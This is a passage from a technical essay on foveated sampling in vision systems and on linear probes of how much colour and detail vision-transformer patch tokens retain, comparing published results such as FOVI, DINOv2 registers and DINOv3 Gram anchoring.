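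Critics of earlier work objected that real objects don't get bigger when they fall at the edge of view, so good colour vision for enlarged patches may not help with ordinary scenes. Haun replies that ordinary scenes are scale-invariant, so they already contain large coloured regions. This is convincing for the colourfulness of a street as a whole, but not for one small object, such as a red button on a distant coat, which the large filters at the edge may average with its surroundings. Both of Haun's sampling rules collect statistics over windows at least a degree in radius, so neither tests whether the model specifies the colour of each small spot. The losses in the acuity table still apply at a fine, fixed scale.

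The design assumption is also the least certain part of the comparison with people. The model doesn't include crowding, which affects the periphery much more than the centre, and Haun notes that nobody knows how crowding changes apparent colour or sharpness. He also says that his analysis concerns the information available to the visual system, and that later stages need not represent colour and sharpness in the same way everywhere. The same caution applies to AI systems that sample the centre of an image more finely than the rest.

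## Systems that sample the centre finely and the surround coarsely

Engineers build vision systems with uneven sampling mainly to save computation. If an image doubles in width and height and the patches stay the same size, a vision transformer has four times as many tokens to process. The attention step, which compares every token with every other, then needs sixteen times as much computation. The human eye's uneven sampling similarly limits how much cortex vision needs. Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026), in *FOVI*, estimate that if the brain gave every part of the visual field as much cortex as it gives the centre, the primary visual cortex would be about 1.2 metres long, some 25 times its actual length.

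### What the spacing of the samples settles

In a single look, a system cannot pick up detail finer than the distance between neighbouring samples, and one can work out this limit from the sampling scheme before running any test. To register a pattern of stripes, for instance, a sensor needs at least two samples for each pair of light and dark stripes. With fewer, it produces either a flat average or a false, coarser pattern. By the data-processing inequality, no later layer can recover the stripes from those samples alone.

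The system's internal state may still specify fine detail at the edge of the image, even though the current samples there are too coarse to supply it. The robot's network may infer that a coat at the edge of the street has buttons because most coats do, or it may have retained that detail from an earlier image, taken when the camera pointed straight at the coat.

### How FOVI places its samples

FOVI, short for foveated vision interface, connects an unevenly spaced sensor to standard kinds of network. Its starting point is a magnification function that vision scientists use to describe the visual cortex:

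M(r) = 1 / (r + a)

Here r is the eccentricity, and M is the length of internal map per degree of the image at that eccentricity. A small value of the constant a concentrates samples in the centre, and as a grows, the sampling approaches an even grid.

If a = 0.5 and the field of view has a radius of 8 degrees, M is 1/0.5 = 2 at the centre and 1/8.5, or about 0.12, at the edge. The centre therefore has 17 times as many samples per degree along a line as the edge. Spacing is the same in both directions at any point, so the centre has 17 × 17 = 289 times as many samples per square degree.

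To turn this function into positions, Blauch and colleagues integrate it, which gives the distance on the internal map between the centre and eccentricity r:

w(r) = ln(r + a) − ln(a)

In the example, w runs from 0 at the centre to ln 17, about 2.83, at the edge. FOVI divides this distance into equal steps and converts each one back into an eccentricity. With four steps, the rings would lie at 0.52, 1.56, 3.69 and 8 degrees. The innermost step covers about half a degree of the image and the outermost covers more than four degrees, but both have the same length on the map.

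FOVI sets the number of samples on each ring so that neighbours on a ring are as far apart as neighbouring rings, which makes the spacing locally even. Older log-polar sensors, which go back to the 1970s, put the same number of samples on every ring. With this magnification function, using the same number stretches the sampled regions, so the spacing depends on direction as well as distance from the centre.

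With 4,096 samples over the 8-degree field, FOVI's rule places neighbouring samples about 0.03 degrees apart at the centre and 0.46 degrees apart at the edge. An even grid with the same number of samples would have a spacing of 0.22 degrees everywhere. On a coat 20 metres away, these spacings correspond to roughly 1, 16 and 8 centimetres. The foveated sensor can pick out a 2-centimetre button at the centre, but at the edge a single sample covers the button and a good deal of cloth. The even sensor cannot pick out the button anywhere in the field. The foveated sensor is finer than the even one only within about 3.6 degrees of the centre, which is a fifth of the field's area, and coarser over the rest.

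An ordinary convolution needs a regular grid, but FOVI's samples don't form one in the image, so Blauch and colleagues define a convolution over neighbourhoods. For each output location, the system finds the *k* nearest samples, measuring distance along the internal map. Each sample's distance on the map and direction in the image determine which weight it gets from one learned square filter. The system multiplies each sample by its weight and adds up the results. A filter for vertical edges responds to vertical edges everywhere, but it spans a tiny region of the image at the centre and a large one in the periphery. Haun's model of human vision likewise repeats one set of filters at different sizes. A convolutional network needs this neighbourhood operation at every layer, whereas a vision transformer needs it only once, to make the patch tokens.

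### An even map of uneven content

FOVI's samples are spaced very unevenly in the image but evenly on its internal map, so each unit near the edge covers far more of the scene than a unit near the centre. The even spacing on the map is a property of the units themselves rather than of what they represent, so it doesn't show that the system treats the whole scene alike.

An encoder that keeps 64 tokens and spaces them with a = 0.5 places about 15 of them in the central disc with a radius of 1 degree, which is 1.6% of the field. About 20 cover everything beyond 4 degrees, which is three quarters of the field. If each token specifies one colour equally well, the same map has uniform content at each location's own grain but not at a fixed fine grain, as with the sensor and the wall chart.

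Blauch and colleagues measured receptive fields in a foveated convolutional network and found that their diameters grew roughly in proportion to eccentricity, and more steeply in later layers, as they do in the primate visual cortex. The growth with eccentricity disappeared in a version of the network that sampled the image almost evenly (a = 50). The researchers point out that this growth follows directly from the sampling, so it is not evidence that the network learned to treat the edge differently.

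### How well the foveated networks classify

Blauch and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each network took about 64 × 64 samples per fixation from pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. It trained on four random fixations near the middle of each picture, and at test time it used up to 20 and averaged their class scores. Accuracy was highest when a, which controls how strongly sampling favours the centre, had an intermediate value of 0.5. It was lower when sampling was more concentrated at the centre or nearly even.

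The authors suggest that this setting suits ImageNet because its photographs tend to show one object of a typical size near the middle. They also found that networks that sampled the image more evenly overfitted more, improving on the training pictures without a matching improvement on new ones. They think foveation kept the networks from learning irrelevant backgrounds. If so, the foveated networks did better partly because they held less information about the surround. However, accuracy rose when fixations could fall over a wider area, which fits poorly with the explanation based on central objects.

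They then fitted the interface to DINOv3, a pre-trained vision transformer. The large version classified 84.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly from a single look of 3,976 pixels. The ordinary model classified 87.1% correctly from 50,176 pixels, but the version with the interface needed only about a third of the computation. It used a milder setting, a = 2.79, which over a radius of 8 degrees would make sampling about 15 times denser per unit area at the centre than at the edge, instead of 289 times.

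It is unclear how much of the 84.4% is due to foveation, because Blauch and colleagues did not run the large model on an evenly sampled picture with equally few pixels. They did run this comparison for the small model.

| Small DINOv3 model, one look | Pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Even sampling, full resolution | 50,176 | 79.4% |
| FOVI, a = 2.79 | 3,976 | 70.0% |
| Even sampling, low resolution | 4,096 | 69.3% |
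| Log-polar sampling | 4,096 | 64.3% |

Foveation added 0.7 percentage points over a plain low-resolution picture. The evenly blurred model retained nearly everything the foveated one did, so the table mainly shows that ImageNet classification needs few pixels. The authors acknowledge that they have tested only image recognition, and have not yet shown that FOVI works for object detection or segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object). Those tasks would be a better test of the surround, because doing well at them requires getting many separate locations right, whereas a single label for the whole photograph can be correct even if the system keeps very little about its edges.

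### Detail from more than one look

FOVI can take several looks, but it combines them only by averaging their class scores. Each look yields its own verdict about the picture, and no internal state brings together what the looks found at different places. With three looks, the large model reached 85.3%, still below the full-resolution model, and used slightly more computation. (Other systems do reconstruct a whole picture from several fixations.)

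A network can instead store the detail. Mall, Jain and Henriques (2026), in *HiResNets*, use the fact that a residual network keeps a running total to which each group of layers adds its output. They hold this total as a map of the whole frame, at a quarter of the input's resolution, and let the layers read and write it only through a foveated view:

x ← x + ψ⁻¹( f( ψ(x) ) )

Here x is the stored map, ψ warps it into a compact log-polar view around a focus point, f stands for the layers, and ψ⁻¹ spreads their output back over the frame. A small predictor sets a new focus point for each stage of the network, so successive stages process different places in fine detail and add their results to the same map.

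This arrangement helped most with small objects. On EgoObjects, a set of videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, the network's detection score at the highest resolution was 45 for small objects and 36 for large ones. A standard detector, YOLOv11, scored 36 and 35. Choosing the focus only once for the whole network lowered accuracy by more than 7%, and fixing it at the centre of the frame lowered accuracy further. Accuracy also fell severely when the stored map no longer preserved the full frame, which is some evidence that the later layers use the detail held there.

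Mall and colleagues describe the result as a complete high-resolution representation, but whether it is complete depends on what goes into the map. If the map starts with fine features from the entire frame, fine detail can survive even at places that no stage focuses on. But Mall and colleagues also derive an equivalent version that saves memory by never building the full map, and the derivation assumes that the map contains only the sum of the foveated updates. In that case, the stored content would be detailed near the focus points and coarse far from them.

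Some systems store little detail and fetch it again when a task needs it. *Foveated Reasoning* (2026) presents FoveateR, a vision-language model that can trigger a closer look while it is generating an answer. The model adds the high-resolution evidence to the same stream of processing and continues generating. Such a model could correctly name the person on a badge at the edge of the street when asked, even though none of its states specified the name a moment earlier.

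Changing the picture between looks would show whether a system had stored a detail or fetched it again, which a correct answer alone can't show. If the name on the badge changed, a system relying on stored detail would give the old name, and one that fetched the detail again would give the new one. This matters for claims about what a system represents, because a system that refetches detail depends on the picture staying available, and its internal state at any one time may be much poorer than its answers suggest.

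In a third kind of design, *FAVE* (Mukherjee and Roy, 2026) adds closer views of a few selected regions to an ordinary view of the whole image, rather than having a single fine centre. An existing model, FastVLM, turns the full picture into 256 tokens. A separate object detector picks up to 16 regions, and FAVE encodes each at its original resolution, then compresses it into one extra token. The language model therefore receives at most 272 image tokens, and any region the detector doesn't pick is represented only in the view of the whole image.

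The extra tokens raised accuracy from 70.73% to 72.04% on questions about attributes such as colour, material and shape in the GQA test set. The gain is small, but it suggests that the general view had lost some colour or detail that the closer views supplied. In a separate experiment on ImageNet pictures with small objects, FAVE classified 50.5% correctly from crops at their original size. A comparable transformer scored 41.1% on the same crops stretched to a standard size, and 32.7% on the whole pictures. The dataset's annotations supplied the object locations, so this experiment measures how well FAVE encodes a region that has already been found.

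### How few pixels a question needs

Gizdov, Ullman and Harari (2025), in *Seeing More with Less*, tested foveated pictures on existing models that answer questions about images. They kept 3% of each picture's pixels, either concentrated around a fixation point or spread evenly, and interpolated the rest to restore the picture to its original size. In both conditions, the encoder receives a regular grid with the usual number of pixels. In the foveated pictures, however, most of the pixels near the edge are interpolated from a few distant samples, so the sampling is uneven even though the grid is regular.

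With equal pixel budgets, foveation improved accuracy by up to 2.7 percentage points on GQA. Gizdov and colleagues also report that models reached up to 80% of their full performance from 3% of the pixels. The supplement to *Seeing more with less* gives the accuracies behind these claims:

| Model and test set | Full picture | Foveated, 3% | Even, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDETR, GQA | 61.7% | 46.8% | 44.1% |
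| ViLT, VQAv2 | 81.6% | 64.9% | 63.0% |
| BLIP-2, VQAv2 | 63.1% | 57.9% | 56.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | 78.3% | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| InstructBLIP, VQAv2 | 73.5% | 66.4% | 66.5% |

On these figures, the models kept between 76% and 92% of their accuracy with foveated pictures, and between 71% and 90% with evenly sampled ones. Foveation helped four of the five models, but most of the retained accuracy did not depend on where the pixels were. The size of the gain also varies between papers. An earlier workshop paper, Gizdov and colleagues' *Variable Resolution Improves Visual Question Answering Under a Limited Pixel Budget* (2024), reported a gain of 3.7 points on GQA.

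The percentage of full performance a model reaches, such as 80%, has no fixed relation to the percentage of the image's content it represents. Many questions in VQAv2 have yes-or-no answers, and a model that saw nothing could get about half of those right. Others concern whatever is in the middle of the photograph, or need only a rough impression of the whole. A model that labels a blurry picture "bathroom" may represent almost nothing about the tiles in the corner. High accuracy from few pixels shows that the test needs few pixels, but it doesn't show what the model represents about anything the questions didn't cover.

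Breaking the score down by type of question gives more information. For MDETR on GQA, without any retraining, the results were:

| What the question concerns | Full picture | Foveated, 3% | Even, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene as a whole | 95.8% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Whether an object is present | 95.6% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| An object's category | 76.0% | 65.8% | 61.3% |
| An object's attributes | 71.2% | 58.2% | 57.6% |
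| Relations between objects | 53.1% | 37.5% | 34.2% |

With the limited pixel budget, the model still recognises the general character of the scene almost as well, but its accuracy on questions about attributes falls by 13 points. The smaller budget therefore seems to remove much of the information the model needs to answer about colour, material and similar attributes. Foveation hardly helps with these questions, and the two sampling schemes tied at 62.6% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on pictures of each kind. These results are averages over all locations, so they don't show whether the losses fall mainly at the edge.

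Gizdov and colleagues moved the fixation point 100 pixels towards each corner, and overall accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the benefit of foveation doesn't depend on a lucky choice of fixation. That is a fair conclusion about average accuracy, but gains on some questions could offset losses on others. With the fixation at the upper left, for example, the model may do better on questions about that corner and worse on questions about the opposite one. One of their examples shows the kind of loss that isn't visible in the average. A model correctly counted three monitors in the evenly sampled version of a picture but missed one in the foveated version. They attribute such errors to objects being far out in the periphery.

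They also compared the schemes on object detection, using only objects that covered the same number of samples under both. Most of these objects were peripheral. One detector, DETR, found slightly more of them in foveated pictures, with an average recall of 38.5 against 37.1 under the other scheme (and 54.8 at full resolution). Since the objects were sampled equally, the advantage probably came from something else, perhaps a sharper centre that made the surroundings easier to guess. Such a guess would fail if the edge of the picture didn't match its middle, as would the label on Dennett's wallpaper.

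### Choosing the pixels for each picture

*LLMind* (Debnath, Bui and colleagues, 2026) places the fine region differently for each image. The system warps the picture so that one region expands and the rest shrinks, samples the warped picture evenly, and then undoes the warp. Four numbers control the warp, and the system adjusts them while a vision-language model answers questions about the image. The best results came from one small model on one test set, A-OKVQA, where it kept 82%, 92% and 97% of its full-resolution accuracy with 1%, 3% and 5% of the pixels. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, kept 63%, 75% and 85% on VQAv2.

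These numbers are a poor measure of what a model can do with few pixels. The system adjusts the warp to bring the model's answer closer to the reference answer, so it uses the correct answer, which a robot on a street would not have, to decide which pixels the model receives. It also consults the full image while it tunes the warp, so "1% of the pixels" describes the input to the vision-language model, not the information available to the whole system.

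The effect appears in questions about a marked region, such as which of two classes an object belongs to. With full pictures, Qwen3-VL answered 50.6% correctly, about the same as guessing between two options. With 10% of the pixels and a tuned warp, it reached 77.5%. Debnath and colleagues think removing clutter helped the model focus on the right evidence. That may explain part of the gain, but the search guided by reference answers would raise the score in any case.

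Their comparison with fixed foveation is more useful because it involves no tuning. At 3% of the pixels on VQAv2, all three models they tested scored lower with a foveated centre than with even sampling (52.0% against 52.7%, 51.6% against 53.3%, and 42.9% against 49.2%). On other test sets, foveation often scored higher. Gizdov and colleagues found gains on VQAv2 for most of their models, so whether a fine centre helps seems to depend on the model and on where in the image the answers lie.

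A higher score also does not imply richer content. In 2020 Arturo Deza and Talia Konkle gave networks pictures whose surround kept only texture-like information, an approach inspired by texture models of human peripheral vision. Debnath and colleagues credit this line of work with showing that a texture-like periphery can improve generalisation and robustness to occlusion. A network can evidently benefit from losing the exact arrangement of things in the periphery, as Blauch and colleagues' foveated networks may have benefited from holding less of the background.

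### Does the network register how finely it sampled?

Gizdov and colleagues also examined the internal states of a convolutional network trained on foveated pictures. They gave it 5,000 central crops, half of them sharp and half blurred because the fixation point lay elsewhere. They took the mean, median and maximum of each of 1,024 feature maps in a deep layer and trained a simple classifier to predict from these values whether a crop was sharp. The classifier was correct for 95.3% of crops not used in its training. With shuffled labels, accuracy was between about 47% and 53%.

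Some units responded more strongly to sharp crops than to blurred ones, and others responded equally to both. The paper concludes that the network learned separate filters for different resolutions. The test supports only the weaker claim that activations differ with resolution. A network trained only on sharp pictures would probably also respond differently to blurred ones, because blur weakens edges.

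The weaker claim is still relevant to whether a system can represent detail as missing. If a network's states were the same for a plain wall and a blurred patterned wall, it would have no basis for treating its representation of the patterned wall as incomplete. This network's states carry information about sharpness, at least for a whole crop, so it could in principle mark some regions as poorly sampled. But the classifier's success doesn't show that any later layer uses the information this way.

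Gizdov and colleagues report that foveated images increased the average attention distance between tokens in transformers by 30%. They compare this with long-range connections in the visual cortex. Tokens at the coarse edge may be drawing on the sharper centre, which would make a token's position an even worse guide to the source of its content. But this figure doesn't measure whether tokens passed colour, layout or anything else about the scene over the extra distance.

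## Testing each location of a representation with probes

A system can sample every part of an image equally finely and still retain more information about some parts than others. A vision transformer's patches are all the same size, but its training may not require each token to retain information about its own patch. Researchers test which tokens do by training probes on individual patch tokens and comparing the probes' scores.

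### Two probes for patch tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) used two such probes on DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. The largest version has 40 layers and turns each 14-pixel-wide patch into a vector of 1,536 numbers.

The first probe predicts the token's position in the grid. It is a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the token's numbers for each cell and picks the cell with the highest sum. The encoder adds position information to every token before the first layer, so this probe tests whether that information is still present at the last layer.

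The second probe rebuilds the patch. A colour patch 14 pixels wide has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values, and a linear layer predicts all of them from the token:

ŵ = Wz + b

Here z is the token, W is a 588 × 1,536 matrix of weights, and b is a list of 588 constants. The error is the distance between the predicted values ŵ and the real pixels.

A token could pass the first test by encoding only its position, without specifying anything about the scene there. The second test does concern the scene, but its single error figure combines colour, brightness and fine detail. A probe that recovers only a patch's average colour gets close to the right pixels on a plain wall but not on a patterned scarf.

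### Tokens that lose their own patch

Darcet and colleagues noticed that a few of DINOv2's output tokens had vectors about ten times as long as the others. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The norms fell clearly into two groups, so the researchers set a cutoff of 150 between them, and 2.37% of tokens exceeded it. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15, only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They mostly came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as pieces of uniform background.

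| Probe result, largest DINOv2 | Normal tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position exactly right | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error in rebuilding the patch | 18.38 | 25.23 |

Uniform patches should be easier to rebuild than detailed ones, so the difficulty of the patches can't explain why the high-norm tokens did worse.

The same tokens did much better on a different test. Darcet and colleagues picked one token at random from each image and trained a classifier to identify the image's category from that token alone. They also ran the classifier on the class token, an extra token that many vision transformers use to summarise the whole image.

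| Categories to tell apart | One normal token | One high-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft models | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car models | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

The gap is only about 3 percentage points on ImageNet but much larger on the finer distinctions. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks learn to recognise patches that add little information, discard the information those patches' tokens hold about their own location, and reuse the tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

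They tested this explanation by adding registers, which are extra tokens tied to no part of the image, and retraining the networks. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared. One register was enough to remove the visible irregularities, though the researchers used four. With registers, a linear probe for segmentation improved from 46.6 to 47.9 on the ADE20K test set. This score is the area where the predicted and true regions of a category overlap, as a percentage of the area covered by either, averaged over categories. Registers improved a method for finding objects without labels far more on DINOv2, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one set of photographs, but made it slightly worse on OpenCLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

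In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons that add very large values to them. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that keeps its registers instead of discarding them at the end, and uses them to exchange global information between images.

A large DINOv2 model does not represent the image evenly, because about one token in forty contains much less information about its own patch than the others do. Most of these patches have little detail to begin with, so the loss hardly affects whether the content is rich. It could still matter for a question such as what colour the sky is.

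### Repeating the tests on other models

The 2023 probe results all came from one very large model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on DINOv2, its predecessor DINO, OpenCLIP and DeiT3, which learns from labelled images. It also tested two hierarchical transformers, Swin and PVT, which merge neighbouring tokens as the image passes through the network. It counted the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers, rather than using a fixed cutoff.

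| Model | Position right, normal / outlier | Error in rebuilding the patch, normal / outlier | Image category right, normal / outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (largest) | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| DINOv2-S (small) | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
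| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

The original result held up well for DINOv2-G. The newer tests report much larger errors than the 2023 tests, probably because the newer errors are squared (18.38 squared is about 338). If so, the two teams' results match almost exactly on normal tokens, and the newer tests found a bigger loss in the outliers.

Parts of the account also held for smaller models. In DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, the outliers came mostly from uniform regions. Probes reconstructed patches less accurately from outliers than from normal tokens, but identified the whole image about 10 points more accurately. Registers again removed the irregularities from DINOv2, the only family for which trained versions with registers were available. However, adding the registers to the class token and the average patch token did not improve classification, so any global information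 in the registers may largely repeat what is in the class token.

The results for position are less consistent. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that outliers do worse than normal tokens in the smaller models too, but in their own figures for OpenCLIP-B, the probe identified the exact position slightly more often from outliers. Its errors on outliers were large, though. Its guesses were on average 6.38 cells from the true position, farther than the 5.35 cells it would have averaged by always guessing the centre. In DeiT3-M, the results for outliers and normal tokens hardly differed.

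Two other claims did not extend beyond DINOv2-G. The bright spots in that model's attention maps coincide with high-norm tokens, but in the next-largest DINOv2 model, some appear where the norms are ordinary. High norms also occur in smaller models, as OpenCLIP-B has at least as many high-norm tokens as a much larger version of the same model.

The two hierarchical models, Swin and PVT, were exceptions to this pattern. Probes reconstructed patches slightly better from Swin's outliers than from its normal tokens. They reconstructed patches worse from PVT's outliers than from its normal tokens, but identified the outliers' positions without error. That perfect score may be misleading, because PVT's final grid has 7 × 7 = 49 cells, so one cell is 2.04% of the tokens, almost exactly the share that counts as outliers. If the highest norms nearly always occurred in the same cell, such as a corner,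 the probe could score 100% by assigning every token with a very high norm to that cell. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the score to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial relations, and both explanations could be true. Both models' large reconstruction errors are also hard to compare with those of the other models, because each of their final tokens covers 32 × 32 pixels and the probe has to predict 3,072 values.

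Every model has a longest 2% of tokens, even one without outliers, such as DINOv2-S. In DINOv2-S, these tokens still scored 9 points lower on position than the rest, and their reconstruction error was about a third higher. They don't come from uniform regions, so part of the difference in reconstruction may be due to busier patches. Still, local content can vary from token to token in a model without outliers.

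### Unevenness without high norms

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a symptom of something more general. Their measure, the Patch Score, is the cosine of the angle between a patch token z and the class token c:

S = (z · c) / (‖z‖ ‖c‖)

A score near 1 means the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, whatever their lengths. The researchers used photographs containing one labelled object and counted how often the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box drawn around that object. For convolutional networks, which have no class token, they used the average of the final features instead.

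| Training | Network | High norms? | Top patch inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Convolutional | No | 68.4% |
| Labels | Transformer | Yes | 42.7% |
| Labels | Transformer with registers | No | 41.5% |
| DINO, no labels | Convolutional | No | 71.1% |
| DINO, no labels | Transformer | No | 45.3% |
| Captions | Convolutional | No | 53.9% |
| Captions | Transformer | Yes | 39.8% |
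| Captions | Transformer with registers | No | 37.6% |

The DINO transformer has no high-norm tokens, yet it does almost as badly as the others, and adding registers doesn't help. In photographs of a dog on a lawn, the patch most similar to the summary of the whole image is more often on the lawn than on the dog.

Shi and colleagues then covered more than half of the patches in the input image, starting with the highest-scoring ones. This did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it by about a percentage point. When they covered the lowest-scoring patches instead, accuracy fell steeply. The lawn itself therefore contributes little to the classification, although its tokens resemble the summary. The researchers infer that attention spreads information about the object into the many background tokens. When they restricted attention in every layer of a small transformer to windows of the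 image, the highest-scoring patch fell inside the box in 59.8% of photographs instead of 50.1%, but classification accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

A high Patch Score on the lawn is good evidence that information about the dog has spread there, but weaker evidence that the network has lost information about the lawn, because a vector of several hundred numbers can hold both. A proper test for this loss would combine the Patch Score with a reconstruction probe, to see whether the probe reconstructs patches worst from the tokens that most resemble the class token.

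In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in how networks handle the class token. This token has a different job from the patch tokens, but standard networks pass both through the same layers. They found that the normalisation step before attention reduces the similarity between the two kinds of token to about zero or below, and that attention then increases it again. They suggest that the network uses capacity to separate tokens that it could have processed separately from the start.

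The researchers gave the class token its own normalisation weights throughout the network, and its own weights for preparing the inputs to attention in the first third of the layers. In a large DINOv2 model, the average segmentation score of a linear probe rose from 64.5 to 66.6, while classification accuracy hardly changed (85.4% before, 85.2% after). The original model already included a modification that prevents high norms, so preventing them can't explain the gain. Models with registers also improved, but a large transformer trained on labels did not. The researchers attributed this to the lack of any training objective for its patch tokens.

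### Local features that fade in long training

Content can also become less local as training goes on. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model and tested it with linear probes during training. Its accuracy at naming the main object kept improving, but its segmentation score peaked after about 200,000 training steps and later fell below its early level.

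The model had registers, and the norms of its patch tokens stayed stable, so high-norm tokens were not the cause. Instead, the patch tokens had become steadily more similar to the class token. Early in training, the patch tokens most similar to a token on a given object were on or near that object. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches were also similar to that token.

The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier copy of the same network as a reference. For each image, it compares every pair of patch tokens in the current network and in the earlier copy, and penalises any difference:

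L = ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖²

X contains the current network's patch tokens, one per row and scaled to length 1, and Y contains those of the earlier copy, so each entry of XXᵀ is the similarity between two patches. Suppose the similarity between a patch of red coat and a patch of brick wall was 0.6 in the earlier copy and is 0.9 in the current network. The pair appears twice in the matrix, so it adds 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 to the penalty, and training pushes the two tokens apart again.

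Siméoni and colleagues added this penalty only after a million training steps, and segmentation improved significantly within the next 10,000. In their comparison of versions, the ADE20K score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier copy processed the images at twice the resolution. Classification accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

The finished model holds a good deal of information about scene layout. The researchers trained one linear layer to predict each patch's category and another to predict its distance from the camera.

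| Model | Segmentation score, ADE20K | Depth error indoors, metres |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 55.9 | 0.309 |
| DINOv2 | 49.5 | 0.372 |
| SigLIP 2 (trained on captions) | 42.7 | 0.494 |

These scores are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show whether the model does better in the middle of an image than at its edges.

Gram anchoring constrains how similar the patch tokens are to one another but doesn't fix the tokens themselves. If the earlier copy of the model had already lost the difference between a red coat and a brown one, matching its similarities would not restore it.

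### Colour and texture in patch tokens

Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured colour more directly in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*. They studied iBOT, a training objective used in both DINOv2 and DINOv3, which hides some patches and trains the network to predict what a second copy of itself produces at those positions. Baxevanakis and colleagues had attributed DINOv2's good scores on position and reconstruction to iBOT, but the models they compared also differed in size, training data and many other respects. Weng and colleagues trained transformers of four sizes with and without iBOT and kept the other settings the same.

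For each patch, a linear probe predicted the average red, green and blue, the distribution of colours, the directions of edges, and several measures of texture and fine detail. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

so 0 means that the probe is no better than guessing and 1 means that it is exact.

In the two smaller models, iBOT made little difference overall, though the last layer's scores for average colour and edge direction improved. In the two larger models, every score fell in the last layer, and the scores for edges and texture fell especially far in the largest. The losses were concentrated in the deeper layers, and some scores rose slightly in earlier layers. Weng and colleagues say that colour and texture became less accessible to a linear probe. They do not claim that the network lost this information. These results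 mean that iBOT is not a general explanation for good reconstruction.

A second test measured how well tokens can be matched to their place in a scene. The researchers cut a piece out of an image, enlarged it, ran it through the network and checked whether its tokens best matched tokens from the right part of the full image. For pieces covering a tenth of the image, iBOT lowered the success rate by 11.8 and 16.9 points in the smaller models and raised it by 3.3 and 4.0 points in the larger ones. In the larger models, then, tokens became easier to match to the right place while their colour became harder to read, so better matching does not show that a network has kept more local information of every kind.

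Weng and colleagues also tried Gram anchoring. In one of the smaller models it raised the matching rate from 24.8% to 30.1%, with little effect on colour and texture. In a larger one, colour and texture again hardly changed unless the earlier copy came from a network trained without iBOT. They then improved, but stayed below that network's own level. These models were much smaller than DINOv3 and learned from far fewer images, so the results may not carry over to it. But they give no reason to assume that DINOv3's cleaner segmentation comes with better information about colour.

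None of these experiments measures colour location by location. Weng and colleagues report colour results by layer, the DINOv3 probe results are averages over test sets, and the studies of high-norm tokens sort tokens by vector length and combine colour and detail in one error measure. We therefore can't tell from these results whether an encoder keeps colour as well at the edges of an image as in the middle.

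A researcher could make the missing measurement fairly easily by fitting the same linear probe and calculating R² separately for each cell of the grid. But the top of an outdoor photograph is often blue or grey, and where colours vary little, R² can be low even if the probe's errors are small. Recolouring the regions of the test images at random would fix this by giving each cell the same variety of colours, although the encoder might handle a purple sky differently from an ordinary one.

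### A token's place and what it is about

Even that measurement would rely on the assumption that information about a patch stays in the token that started there. Darcet and colleagues' results show that this assumption is unsafe. From a single normal token, their classifier picked the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories about two thirds of the time. A patch 14 pixels wide rarely shows enough to identify the category, so most of the information must have come from other parts of the image through attention.

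The robot's encoder could therefore fail a test of colour at the left edge even if it still represents the coat's colour, because a token that first encoded pavement may now hold it. To find it, a researcher has to probe each token for the colour of every patch, not only its own. A 16 × 16 grid has 256 tokens and 256 patches, which makes 65,536 combinations. The results would form a map for each patch, showing where in the grid its colour can be recovered.

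Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so a token that encodes only its own patch's colour will still predict the colour of the next patch fairly well. A fair test compares a probe on the token with a probe on the pixels of the token's own patch. If the token predicts a distant patch better than those pixels do, the encoder has moved information about the distant patch into the token, or has at least inferred it from the rest of the scene. *Conditional probing* proposes the same kind of comparison for language models.

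Another approach is to give one probe all the tokens at once. This comes closest to the measure R(*q*, *x*), which asks what the whole state specifies about location *x*. But with 256 tokens of 1,536 numbers each, the probe has 393,216 inputs, and a predictor that large can easily fit accidents of its training images. (Decoders that rebuild the whole image face the same difficulty.)

### Interpreting success and failure

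A linear probe can miss information that is fully present. Suppose two numbers in a token are each 1 or −1, and the coat is red when they are equal and brown when they differ. The token determines the colour, but no weighted sum of the two numbers can classify all four combinations correctly. A probe that multiplies them classifies all four correctly, and a later layer of the network might do the same.

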